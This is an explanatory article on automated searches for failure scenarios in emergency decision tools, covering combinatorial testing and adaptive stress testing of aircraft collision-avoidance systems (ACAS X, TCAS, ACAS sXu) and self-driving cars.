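# Searching for disaster scenarios in which emergency decision tools fail

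## What emergency decision tools do and how their failures are searched for

Emergency decision tools are computer programs that help officials, dispatchers and the public decide what to do before and during an accident or disaster. Some forecast where incidents will occur, some recommend where to station ambulances or which crew to send, and some advise on whether and when to evacuate. Their worst failures may come from a mix of conditions that nobody thought to test, such as a moderate wind combined with one closed road and a badly timed mobile network outage. Since about 2010, engineers who test aircraft systems and self-driving cars have developed algorithms that search for such conditions automatically by running a simulator many times and steering the runs towards failure. The same algorithms suit emergency tools, but far fewer people have applied them there.

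*Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Response* (Mukhopadhyay, 2023) divides everyday emergency response into four problems. Prediction means estimating how likely an accident is in each area from past incidents, weather, traffic and time of day. Detection means identifying incidents from traffic cameras, social media or drivers' apps, ideally before anyone phones. Allocation means positioning responders before incidents happen, and dispatch means choosing which of them to send. Allocation relies on the forecast, so a forecasting error can leave ambulances in the wrong places.

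In large disasters, emergency managers must also plan evacuations. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) offers them a free program called HURREVAC, short for Hurricane Evacuation. According to FEMA's *HURREVAC* (2024), it combines live forecasts and storm-surge models from the National Hurricane Center with clearance times, the hours needed to evacuate an area. Researchers were still refining it for the Gulf Coast in September 2026, according to Texas A&M's *Research collaboration helps Gulf Coast plan hurricane evacuations* (2026). For wildfires, agencies in the western United States use AI-powered cameras, satellite systems and weather models to spot fires sooner, according to Falconer's *How AI is playing a growing role in wildfire response* (2026). California's state fire agency has AI mapping of buildings and evacuation routes across 31 million acres, according to FireRescue1's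 *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026). Assigning crews is still a research problem. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* (2026) presents a program that forecasts the growth of several fires at once and divides the available crews among them. One test case covered seven fires and 21 crews in Northern California in early July 2024.

How well these tools work depends heavily on where they are used. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review by Europe's science academies for the European Commission, found that AI is strongest on frequent, data-rich hazards such as floods and wildfires, and poorly suited to situations that are new or lack training data. The review adds that a flood forecaster that performs well in one river basin may fail in another because the hydrology, sensors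 or historical records differ. So even when a tool has a good record elsewhere, an agency still mostly doesn't know under what conditions it will fail locally.

### How people test for failure now

The most familiar method is for experts to write scenarios by hand. In *Disaster scenarios under the purview of discrete mathematical modelling*, Kieseberg, Celic and colleagues define an exercise scenario as a context and a series of events that are possible "but not necessarily probable". A designer can vary the events' order, spacing in time, geographic spread and visibility.

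Flood engineers have made this search more systematic. In *Quantifying System Limits*, Reinert, Klopries and colleagues (2026) propose FLOOD-ST, a stress test that combines three storm shapes (a stationary cloudburst, a moving storm, several rain cells in succession) with dry, average or saturated soil, and then with breakdowns such as clogged bridges or dead pumps. For a built-up part of the Emscher catchment in Germany, they set up four scenarios with 120 mm of rain in three hours on wet ground: everything working, pumps out, bridges partly blocked upstream, and bridges partly blocked downstream. They also argue against testing only the extremes, because the logic that controls a pump may sit idle in dry conditions, be overwhelmed in saturated ones, and go wrong only in between.

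Infrastructure stress tests mostly examine pipes, roads and power lines, one network at a time. Cheshomi, Aydin and Comes (2026) reviewed 72 studies in *A scoping review and stress testing framework*, and 66 of them covered a single sector. Most began from a named hazard, usually a climatic one such as flood or drought. Software that advises people while a network is failing needs separate tests.

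Replaying a past disaster takes less imagination than inventing one. According to Firehouse's *Orange County, CA, Fire Authority to Test Software* (2026), the California agency is to test software that lets incident commanders revisit historical wildfires and try different responses. *Designing Decision Support Systems for Emergency Response* (Pettet, Baxter and colleagues, 2022) evaluated its accident forecasts on three years of crashes on Tennessee's interstate highways. Replayed events are realistic because they happened. But if the tool recommends something the real commanders did not do, the record doesn't show what would have followed, so a simulator has to estimate it. There are also few large disasters on record to replay.

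Combinatorial testing instead guarantees coverage. A covering array of strength $t$ is a list of scenarios in which every combination of values of any $t$ parameters occurs at least once. Kieseberg, Gerner and colleagues (2025) built such arrays for a production facility, with five parameters of three values each, at strengths two to five. Strength five requires all $3^5 = 243$ scenarios, and lower strengths need fewer. They also built sets of event sequences in which every ordering of any two or any three events occurs, possibly with other events in between. Twelve events can happen in 479,001,600 orders, but two tests, one sequence and its reverse, are enough to put every pair of events in both orders.

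Simos (2025), in *Applications of Combinatorial Designs to Software Engineering, Cyber Security and Disaster Science*, applied the idea to bushfires by reordering the weather states of a fire with a strength-three array, running the results in a fire simulator, and measuring the speed of spread, the area burned and the towns affected. The reordered weather may be physically impossible. Garn, Troumpoukis and colleagues (2025), in *On integrating complex hazard dependencies into descriptive disaster scenario generation approaches*, therefore include dependencies between hazards, drawn from past sequences of events and from the literature on cascading disasters.

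The remaining method is random sampling, or Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws scenarios from assumed probability distributions. The most common designs in the review by Cheshomi and colleagues combine fixed scenarios with probabilistic elements of this kind.

### A failure that all four methods can miss

An imaginary wildfire evacuation adviser is tested on scenarios with ten parameters, such as wind speed, ignition point, hour of day and which road is closed. Each parameter has four possible values, so there are $4^{10} = 1{,}048{,}576$ scenarios. If the adviser fails only when six specific parameters each take one particular value, whatever the values of the other four, it fails in $4^4 = 256$ scenarios, or one in 4,096.

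When a tool fails at only one of the 4,096 settings of the six parameters that matter, twenty expert-written scenarios or thirty replays will almost certainly miss the failure unless somebody already suspects the weakness. A combinatorial list of strength three guarantees only that every combination of values for any three parameters is tested. A list of 200 tests covers at most 200 of the 4,096 settings, and guaranteeing that the failure is found would take at least 4,096 tests. A thousand scenarios drawn uniformly at random miss it with probability $(1 - 1/4096)^{1000} \approx 0.78$.

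Uniform draws also make a bad combination easier to find than it would be with realistic probabilities. If each of the six values has a real chance of one in ten, and they occur independently, the combination has a probability of one in a million. A tester who samples from those realistic probabilities needs about three million runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Real hazards, however, are not independent. In the July 2021 floods in Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands, extreme rain, saturated soil, clogged bridges and late warnings occurred together, as Reinert and colleagues recount. The true probability of a bad combination can therefore be far higher than the product of the separate probabilities, and still low enough for a thousand random runs to miss it.

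Some failures in practice depend on six factors at once. Simos shows a crash from simulated tests of a car's automatic emergency braking, in a scene with pedestrians and another vehicle. Changing any one of six parameters, such as a pedestrian's starting speed or position, prevented the crash.

### The parts of a search

Unlike all four methods, search algorithms use the result of each run to choose the next scenario. Reinert and colleagues concede that FLOOD-ST covers only scenario types fixed in advance. As future work, they propose this kind of adversarial search to find the most damaging storms that are still physically plausible. The vocabulary for such searches comes largely from engineering, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets it out in general form.

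The *system under test* is the tool whose failures the tester is looking for, here the evacuation adviser. The tester treats it as a black box, feeding it conditions and observing its advice without needing to analyse the code or neural network inside. A *simulator* models the fire, the traffic and how people respond to the advice. A *scenario*, written $x$, specifies everything the tester controls. It may consist of fixed *scenario parameters*, such as the ignition point, or of a series of *disturbances* $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_T)$, such as a wind shift or a lost sensor reading at each time step. Series are much harder to search because the number of possibilities grows exponentially with their length.

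The *disturbance model* $p(x)$ gives each scenario a probability, or a probability density if the parameters vary continuously. Experts can specify it from their own knowledge or fit it to data. The *failure event* $F$ is the set of scenarios whose simulated runs end in failure, by a definition that a program can check. Testers of aircraft systems often define failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. For the adviser, $F$ might contain every scenario in which fire reaches an evacuation road while cars are still on it.

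The *failure margin* $m(x)$ measures how far a run stayed from that event. It is zero or more when the run is safe and negative when it fails. For the adviser, it could be the number of minutes from when the last car leaves the road to when the fire arrives.

In the imaginary example, the margin helps the search if each of the six dangerous values shrinks it a little, regardless of the other values. The search can then start from any scenario, try the three other values of each parameter in turn, and keep whichever value gives the smallest margin. It reaches the failure within 31 runs. If the margin instead stays flat until all six values coincide, it gives the search no guidance, and the search does no better than chance. Which case applies depends on the tool and on how well the tester chose the margin, and is hard to know beforehand.

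If testers write the failure event in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events over time, software can compute a margin called robustness. Corso and colleagues note that variables with large numerical values can dominate this margin, so if the definition of failure combines acres burned with minutes of delay, the search may end up guided by acres alone.

### Three tasks

With these parts in place a tester can set three different tasks. *Falsification* is the search for any failing scenario at all:

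$$\text{find } x \text{ such that } x \in F.$$

*Most-likely failure analysis* looks for the failing scenario to which the disturbance model gives the highest probability or density:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x \in F} \; p(x).$$

*Failure probability estimation* adds up the probability of everything that fails, with a sum in place of the integral when the parameters are discrete:

$$P(F) = \int_{F} p(x)\, dx.$$

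The most likely failure can account for only a small part of a tool's total probability of failure. If a tool has one failing scenario with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 50,000 others with a probability of 1 in a million each, the others together have a probability of 5 per cent, fifty times that of the most likely one. An engineer looking for a fault to fix can start from any failing scenario, but a regulator deciding whether to approve the tool needs the total probability of failure.

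A search for the most likely failure has to weigh danger against likelihood. It can reduce the margin $m(x)$ until a run fails, then look for failing scenarios with a higher likelihood $p(x)$. Or it can minimise $m(x) - \lambda p(x)$ throughout, where the tester chooses $\lambda$ to set the weight given to likelihood. Corso and colleagues suggest that this second objective may be easier to optimise.

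Several families of algorithms can run the search. Evolutionary search keeps the scenarios with the smallest margins, alters and recombines them, and repeats. Gradient methods calculate which small change to a scenario lowers the margin fastest, which requires more access to the simulator and the tool than a black box allows. Surrogate models, which are faster approximations of a slow simulator, help to choose which scenarios to run in full. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train an adversary to pick each disturbance based on what has happened so far, and adaptive stress testing uses it to look for the most likely failure. Sampling methods draw scenarios from a distribution weighted towards failure and then correct for the weighting, so they can also estimate $P(F)$.

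A search that finds no failures does not prove that the tool is safe. In their summary of these methods, researchers at the Stanford AI Lab wrote that how confident a tester can be after such a search is an unsolved question.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

All of this requires a failure event that a program can check. That is fairly easy for a car, because the simulator can register the moment it hits a pedestrian. An evacuation adviser has no equivalent, partly because it can do harm by recommending evacuation as well as by failing to. *Hurricanes Routinely Threaten the Texas Coast* (Bruess, 2026) calls the 2005 evacuation in Southeast Texas "one of the worst-executed mass evacuations in American history". A definition of failure that counts only people caught by the storm would give a perfect score to a tool that always recommends leaving. Incident detection has the same problem.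 Pettet and colleagues point out that an alert for every report on a traffic app would catch many or most real crashes, but would waste ambulances if one were sent each time. Someone has to decide how many needless evacuations or ambulance trips to accept to avoid one missed emergency, because a simulator cannot determine that.

When crews are scarce, a fire that grows is not in itself evidence of bad advice. With 21 crews and seven fires, for example, even a good plan leaves some fires with few crews or none. A fairer test compares the tool's decision with another decision in the same scenario and looks for an *avoidable failure*, one that a better decision would have prevented. *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression* compares its program with simple rules that could serve as baselines: send crews at random, to the nearest fire, to the largest fire, or to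 wherever the next crew is expected to save the most land. A tester could define failure as doing worse than the nearest-fire rule. The amount of land burned still depends on the fire-spread model, so errors in that model affect any margin measured in acres.

A decision can also cause harm long after it is made. Sending out an ambulance now leaves a gap in coverage, and someone may die because of it an hour later, after a dozen other decisions. Mukhopadhyay notes that sending the closest responder is not always best in the long run, but that law and ethics may require it for critical incidents. A slow response later in the day may then result from this rule rather than from a fault in the software.

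Scoring something available at once, such as forecast accuracy, avoids the wait but may not show how much a failure delays responders. In the Tennessee work, Pettet and colleagues connected their forecasting models to the program that places responders. The models with the best standard accuracy scores cut response times by less than models with worse scores. A search for large forecast errors could therefore find only errors that cause no delays.

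The outcome also depends on whether people follow the tool's advice. According to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit's *HURREVAC* page, the program "cannot make the evacuation decision for you", and officials may overrule it. Residents may then ignore the officials. Bittle (2026), in *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, similarly writes that alerts written by chatbots could help if people take them seriously. A tester can leave people out and judge the advice alone, but will then count blunders that any competent official would catch. If the simulator includes officials and residents, some of the failures it finds will be cases where simulated people disregarded good advice. Including them also requires a model of human behaviour, and SAPEA's experts observe that behaviour, unlike weather, offers no objective ground truth to check a model against. Running both versions seems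 sounder, since a failure that occurs in both is hard to blame on the simulated people.

A search cannot find failures whose causes the simulator leaves out. Jason Fallon, a division chief at the US Wildland Fire Service, told Falconer that a model might have no record that the residents at the end of a road have no vehicles and need help to leave. If the simulator also gives every household a car, no search over winds and road closures will find that failure. To find it, the tester must first make car ownership one of the scenario parameters.

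## Aircraft collision avoidance: searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to look for a system's most likely failure. Engineers developed it on software that keeps aircraft from colliding, which large transport and cargo aircraft must carry in the United States and many other countries. The software tracks nearby aircraft and, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) has done this since 1993. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) developed a successor, ACAS X, partly because TCAS would give too many unnecessary alerts in heavier air traffic. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in 2018, and a variant for autonomous fixed-wing drones was being flight-tested in 2026, according to AIN's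 *Reliable Completes Detect and avoid Tests Near Airports* (2026).

The failure is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. No design can rule it out, because sensors are imprecise, pilots take time to respond, and a system that alerted at every approach would be unusable. In one set of nearly six million simulated encounters, the probability of a near mid-air collision was about 2.2 in 10,000 with TCAS and 1.7 in 10,000 with ACAS X, according to figures in *Adaptive Stress Testing* by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018). The developers wanted to know what the remaining cases looked like. Mathematical proofs could cover only simplified versions of the system, and random sampling would have needed an enormous number of runs to find a useful collection of failures. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues proposed a directed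 search in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015) and tried it on an FAA prototype.

### The test as a decision process

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a series of choices. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each possible next state, and a reward for each step. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. Engineers normally use such a model to find good decisions, and the FAA's developers derived ACAS X's advice from one.

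AST uses the same mathematics to search for the system's failures. The state covers everything in the simulator, including the aircraft, the pilots and the software under test. The actions are disturbances, such as one pilot tightening a turn. At each step, here one second, a learning algorithm chooses a disturbance $x_t$ and the simulator advances the state, including any advice the software gives. The simulator returns the probability of that disturbance in the current state $s_t$, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance $d$, the failure margin for this problem. For two aircraft, $d$ is the distance between them when they are closest.

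The algorithm receives a reward at each step, and tries to make the total as large as possible:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{while the run continues} \\ R_F & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \end{cases}$$

The constant $R_F$ is zero or more. For a run that fails after $T$ disturbances, the total is

$$G = R_F + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) = R_F + \log \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid s_t).$$

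The product on the right is the probability of the sequence of disturbances from a given starting state, or its probability density when the disturbances vary continuously. Since $R_F$ is the same for every failing run and the logarithm is an increasing function, the failing run with the largest total reward is the most likely. This holds only if late rewards count as much as early ones, so AST does not use the discounting that is common in reinforcement learning.

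The logarithm is needed because reinforcement learning adds rewards, while the probabilities of successive disturbances multiply. Suppose one failing path consists of three disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and another of three with probability 0.2 each. The first path has a probability of 0.0025 and the second 0.008, so the second is over three times as likely. Adding the probabilities would rank the first path higher, at 1.01 against 0.6. Adding their natural logarithms gives about −5.99 for the first and −4.83 for the second, which correctly ranks the second higher. In a test of an evacuation adviser, this reward would score three slightly unusual wind shifts above two ordinary ones and a very rare gust.

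The miss distance matters most before the search has found any failure. The first version of the reward gave every run that ended safely a score of minus infinity. A near miss therefore scored the same as an uneventful flight, and Lee and colleagues note that the search was largely sampling at random. They replaced the infinite penalty with one that shrinks as the aircraft pass closer together.

This repair makes the units of distance important. One failing encounter they found has a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, whose natural logarithm is about −40. If $R_F$ is zero and distance is in feet, a safe run in which the aircraft pass 1,000 feet apart loses 1,000 points for the miss, so the failure scores higher. If distance is in miles, the same miss loses only 0.19 points. A safe run with a log-density of −20 would then beat the failure, and the search would return an uneventful flight. *The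 Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) avoids this by making the miss-distance penalty optional and subtracting a large constant from every run that ends safely, so that even a very unlikely failure scores higher.

### Searching the tree of possible runs

Lee and colleagues maximise the reward with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known for its use in computer Go. The root of the tree is the start of the encounter, each branch is a possible disturbance, and each node is the situation that results from a sequence of disturbances. The tree begins empty, and every simulated run adds to it.

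A run starts at the root and follows branches already in the tree. At each node $s$, the algorithm takes the branch $x$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,x) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,x)}}.$$

Here $Q(s,x)$ is the average reward that earlier runs collected from that branch onwards, $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node, and $N(s,x)$ is the number of times the search has taken the branch. The second term is large for branches the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets its weight. When the run reaches a situation outside the tree, the algorithm adds a node for it and completes the run with random disturbances. It then uses the rewards to update the averages along the path.

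Pilots' commands vary continuously, so the algorithm could try a new disturbance on every visit and never learn whether an old one was promising. Progressive widening prevents this by adding a branch to a node only while it has fewer than $kN(s)^{\alpha}$ branches, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to the node. In the two-aircraft tests, $k$ was 0.5 and $\alpha$ was 0.85, so after 2,000 visits the root has about 320 branches, each tried about six times on average.

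The search also couldn't save a situation and return to it later, because the FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that keeps information in memory between steps that the search can't read. Lee and colleagues solved this through the simulator's random number generator, whose numbers look random but are fully determined by a starting value, the seed. Their search chooses a new seed at every step instead of choosing the disturbance directly. To return to an earlier situation, it resets the simulator and replays the same seeds in order.

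The simulator therefore needs only three commands: reset, advance one step with a given seed, and report whether the run is over. Picking seeds uniformly at random produces disturbances with the frequencies in the disturbance model, and engineers can reproduce a failure from its list of seeds to study it. But two neighbouring seeds can produce completely different turns, so finding one that works gives no hint about which to try next.

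### The encounters and the failures

Each search began from a fixed encounter. For two aircraft, Lee and colleagues drew the starting positions, speeds and headings from a statistical model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had fitted to radar data from across US airspace. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres before any advice, and the same model gave their probabilities. The simulated pilots always obeyed the system's advice, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after any later one. The sensors had no noise. In encounters between three aircraft, the testers placed the aircraft at equal angles around a circle, flying towards the centre, so that without intervention they would meet after about 40 seconds.

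The tree search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In the other encounters, there may have been no failure to find, or the search may have stopped too soon. Given equal computing time on the same laptop, random sampling found no near mid-air collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters, while the tree search found more as its time increased. Comparing them by time rather than by number of runs was fair to random sampling, which doesn't spend time maintaining a tree.

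Failures rarely had a single cause, and many depended on the pilots' delay in responding. In one, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot responded, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft, towards it. The system reversed its instruction too late for the pilot to react, and the near-collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. In another encounter with a similar crossing, one aircraft was also turning at about one and a half times the standard rate, which left less time to act.

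Some of the other failures depended on odd behaviour by the simulated pilots, such as accelerating in the wrong direction during the delay or suddenly flying towards an aircraft that they were about to pass safely. Real systems issue an earlier traffic alert that makes such blunders less likely, but the simulator didn't include it. So, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, these failures are even rarer in reality than in their model. The designers could have made ACAS X intervene earlier to prevent them, but it would then have issued more needless alerts on ordinary flights.

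The clearest fault appeared with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, using messages that determine which one will climb and which will descend. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages normally stays level while the others go around it. In some of the encounters, all three received conflicting messages, so all three held the same vertical speed and drew closer together. The ACAS X team already knew of this problem and was working on it, but the search found it without being told to look for it, which is good evidence that the method can find real defects. In another three-aircraft encounter, one aircraft was caught between two others, and it's unclear whether any advice could have saved it. Unavoidable failures were far more common in tests of self-driving cars.

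Lee and colleagues use the density of each of these failure paths as a relative measure of how likely it is. A density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ does not mean that the encounter happens once in 200 quadrillion flights, because any exact path has a probability of zero when the commands vary continuously, and the density depends on the units and the number of steps. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, reject even the relative comparison, because the density at one point leaves out all the similar paths that also fail. They warn that people may take such tiny numbers as a sign of very low risk.

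Their objection is especially strong when two failures differ in duration. Changing the units multiplies the density by the same factor at every step, so it can reverse whether a 36-second failure or a 48-second one ranks as more likely. Even when the durations are equal, the most likely path can differ from how a system usually fails, which is a problem for any ranking of failures by realism.

### Testing one version against another

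When a new system replaces an old one, engineers especially want to know which situations it handles worse. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, searched for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS doesn't. They ran two copies of the simulator side by side, one with each system, and fed both the same seeds. If $g_1$ is the final reward in the ACAS X simulator, meaning $R_F$ for a failure or $-d$ for a safe ending, and $g_2$ is the same for TCAS, the total reward is

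$$G = g_1 - g_2 + \sum_t \left( \log p_{1,t} + \log p_{2,t} \right).$$

The search therefore scores higher when the ACAS X aircraft come close together and the TCAS aircraft stay apart, and the logarithms make the score higher when the disturbances in both simulators are more likely. Testers could instead find ACAS X failures first and then replay them with TCAS, but they would spend much of the search on encounters in which both systems fail.

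The team searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters and kept the ten best paths from each. Each encounter took three hours on one processor, or 8,100 processor-hours in all. Of the 27,000 paths, 28 ended in a near-collision, and they came from 10 of the starting encounters. The team had also added a penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against the advice, because the developers already knew about that case and wanted to find others. Evidently, the disturbance model alone had not made that case unlikely enough to keep it out of the results.

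In one of these encounters, both aircraft were moving vertically at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X told them to level off, but they couldn't do so in time and crossed in altitude. It then strengthened its original advice, which now directed them toward each other. In the same encounter with TCAS, which gave no advice, the aircraft passed safely. ACAS X tends to alert later, which avoids many unnecessary warnings but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. The team judged all the failures to be rare in operation, including one with a density of $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$, about a million billion times that of this encounter. This is another reason not to treat the densities as a guide to real risk.

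Lee and colleagues report that, with the roles reversed, the same amount of searching found 39 near-collisions for TCAS, from 22 starting encounters. In one, TCAS first gave advice just as the aircraft crossed in altitude. Following the advice brought them closer, TCAS reversed it, and because of the pilots' delay the aircraft crossed twice more before the near-collision. The larger count for TCAS agrees with random simulations, which also found ACAS X safer. But the count alone is weak evidence, because several of the ten paths from one encounter may be nearly the same failure.

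The same arrangement suits an emergency tool after a software update, with the new version in the first simulator and the old one in the second. For an evacuation adviser, the search would look for fires in which the old advice got everyone out and the new advice did not. Such a failure is probably avoidable, since the old version avoided it. But identical seeds guarantee identical disturbances only until the two versions behave differently. After that, the simulators may draw different disturbances, and the old version may have succeeded only because it faced easier ones. Testers can check by replaying the exact disturbances from the failed run with the old version. Finding faults that both versions share requires an ordinary search.

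### A learned adversary for small drones

The FAA is also developing a version for small drones, ACAS sXu, for which a failure is two drones passing within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, Lipkis, Lee and colleagues replaced the tree search with proximal policy optimisation, an algorithm that trains a neural network in small steps, and found failures much more effectively. They also stress that the search needs little expert guidance. Testers who steer random sampling towards the failures they expect may miss unexpected ones, which defeats the purpose of independent testing.

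A search tree covers only the encounter at its root, so every new starting point needs a new search. A trained network, called a failure policy, instead takes any state and proposes the disturbance most likely to lead to a failure from there. Unlike the tree search, it needs access to the simulator's state. In the ACAS sXu tests, the disturbances were the pilots' turns, vertical speeds and accelerations, and the pilots followed advice after one second. Lipkis and Agogino report in their slides that the trained policy caused a failure in 97 per cent of runs. This figure measures how well the policy learned to cause failures and does not estimate how often they would occur in service.

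To estimate how often a system would fail, Lipkis and Agogino sample disturbances from a distribution $q$ centred mostly on the failure policy's choices. They count each failing run as $p(x)/q(x)$ of a failure instead of one, which corrects for making failures artificially common. They tested this on a toy problem in which gusts push an aircraft sideways as it approaches a runway and nothing steers it back. The true probability of missing the runway is about $4.0 \times 10^{-13}$, so random sampling would need more than two trillion runs on average to produce one failure. After 25,000 training runs and ten million sampled runs, their estimate was $3.3 \times 10^{-13}$, with a standard error of $1.4 \times 10^{-13}$. That is impressive for such a rare event but still imprecise, and they warn that an incompletely trained policy makes the estimate too low.

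### When the result comes only at the end

Some programs take all their inputs at once and return a complete plan, so there are no intermediate steps to reward. Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested one such program in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*. It turns a list of waypoints and winds into a predicted flight path for the autopilot. They defined a failure as a turn whose stated length differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

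The search treats each waypoint, together with its wind, as one step. It builds a flight plan waypoint by waypoint, runs the program once when the plan is complete, and passes the result back through the tree. All intermediate rewards are zero. A run that ends safely scores $\log p - d$, and a failing run scores 100 times that amount. Here $d$ is negative for a failure and more negative for worse failures, so severe failures usually receive a large bonus. But multiplying by 100 also magnifies negative scores. A mild failure on an unlikely flight plan can therefore score far below a safe run, so testers who care about mild failures would need a different reward.

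Moss and colleagues gave each method 5,000 runs on flights from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 waypoints. The cross-entropy method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the runs that came closest to failure. Another method drew routes from a database of published flight procedures, which the developers already used for testing.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | Run with the first failure |
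|---|---|---|
| AST with tree search | 4,394 | 61 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| Random sampling | 5 | 128 |
| Published routes | 0 | none |

The 4,394 failures include many repeats. Many came from two identical waypoints in a row, and some differed only slightly from one another, because the search keeps looking for more likely versions of a failure it has already found. Tests of self-driving cars had the same problem. The failures that only AST found were more useful. In these, two waypoints were close together but not identical. In one example they were about 486 feet apart, and the predicted turn ran roughly three nautical miles too far. Since the published routes produced no failures, a pilot would probably meet this fault only with an unusual flight plan. Moss and colleagues add that finding out whether a case affects the aircraft would require running it through the full flight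 management system.

### What an emergency tool must supply

To use AST on an evacuation adviser, a tester needs a simulator that can advance the fire, the traffic and the adviser together in steps of, say, ten minutes. It must accept a disturbance or a seed at each step and report the probability of what it drew. If the search can't read the simulator's state, the simulator must also reproduce a run exactly from the same seeds. This could fail if the adviser depends on a live weather feed or an online service, so the tester would need to record or simulate those inputs. The simulator also needs to be fast. If one simulated fire takes ten minutes of computing, 2,000 runs, the number used for each two-aircraft encounter, would take about two weeks on one processor.

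AST suits problems that unfold over time. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which tests robots by varying fixed settings, does not use AST because AST focuses on sequences. A tester who only wants to vary the ignition point and the closed road can use a simpler search. The flight-management study shows that AST can still suit a tool with a single output, provided the tool's inputs form a natural sequence, such as road closures in the order they occur.

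Testers also need a disturbance model they can defend, because it determines which failure counts as most likely. The aircraft testers had radar data from a whole country's airspace. Wildfire testers can use weather records for the wind, but they have much less data on how a phone outage spreads or how many households ignore an evacuation order. Koren and colleagues list as limitations of AST the need for accurate models of everyone in the scenario and the risk that the search settles on a failure that is the most likely only among similar ones.

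Treating each step as independent can be a serious mistake even when the records are good. Suppose the wind blows in a dangerous direction in 10 per cent of ten-minute steps, and the adviser fails if this lasts for an hour. If the model draws the wind independently at each step, the probability of six dangerous steps in a row is one in a million. If instead a dangerous wind has an 80 per cent chance of continuing into the next step, the probability is $0.1 \times 0.8^5$, or about 3 per cent. AST can handle this if the current wind is part of the state, because the probability of each disturbance can depend on the state. If the tester leaves the wind out of the state, the search will treat an ordinary hour of steady wind as very unlikely and may instead report a failure that is actually much less likely.

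## Self-driving cars: unavoidable, repeated and unrealistic failures

When engineers moved adaptive stress testing from aircraft to cars, the search found crashes easily, but many of them were no help in improving the car. In some, a pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. Others were nearly identical to one another. Related methods produced crashes in which another vehicle moved in ways no real vehicle could. A search for failures in an emergency tool is likely to have the same problems, so the remedies driving researchers have tried are worth examining.

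### A car at a crosswalk

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) simulated one car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour on an otherwise empty two-lane road. The car followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for keeping a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers adapted the formula to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle, and the car ignored anyone still on the kerb. They knew this was unsafe, but they wanted to test the search, not build a good driver.

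At each time step, the search set six disturbances for each pedestrian. Two were the pedestrian's acceleration along and across the road, and four were errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. A crash could therefore result from unusual pedestrian movement, measurement errors or both. The disturbance model was a normal distribution centred on zero, so the most likely case was a pedestrian walking straight on at a steady speed and being measured without error.

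The reward had the same structure as in the aircraft tests, but with a substitute for the log-probability of each disturbance:

$$r_t = -\log(1 + M_t).$$

Here $M_t$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from the average one. The substitute can rank failures in the wrong order. It gives one disturbance of ten standard deviations a penalty of $\log 11 \approx 2.4$ and ten disturbances of one standard deviation a total penalty of $10 \log 2 \approx 6.9$, so the search prefers the single large disturbance. Under the normal distribution itself, log-density falls with $M^2/2$, so the ten small disturbances have more than $10^{19}$ times the density of the large one. Later car studies used $-M_t$, which scores the two cases equally. The "most likely failure" in this work is therefore the most likely one according to a rough substitute for probability.

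Koren and colleagues compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trained a neural network to choose disturbances based on the relative positions and speeds of the car and pedestrians. Both methods found crashes from all three starting arrangements. A score closer to zero means a more likely crash, and distances are measured from the middle of the nearer lane.

| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search score | Same path without sensor errors | Network score | Simulator steps, one tree search | Simulator steps, network |
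|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m away | −131 | −71 | −62 | 4.9 million | 0.8 million |
| One, 4 m away | −38 | −15 | −1.7 | 18,500 | 0.8 million |
| Two, on opposite sides | −161 | −104 | −52 | 16.1 million | 1 million |

Each time, the network found crashes that were more likely than tree search's. Much of the difference came from sensor errors, because tree search left small ones throughout the run and together they made its crashes less likely. The network's crashes were still more likely when sensor errors were excluded.

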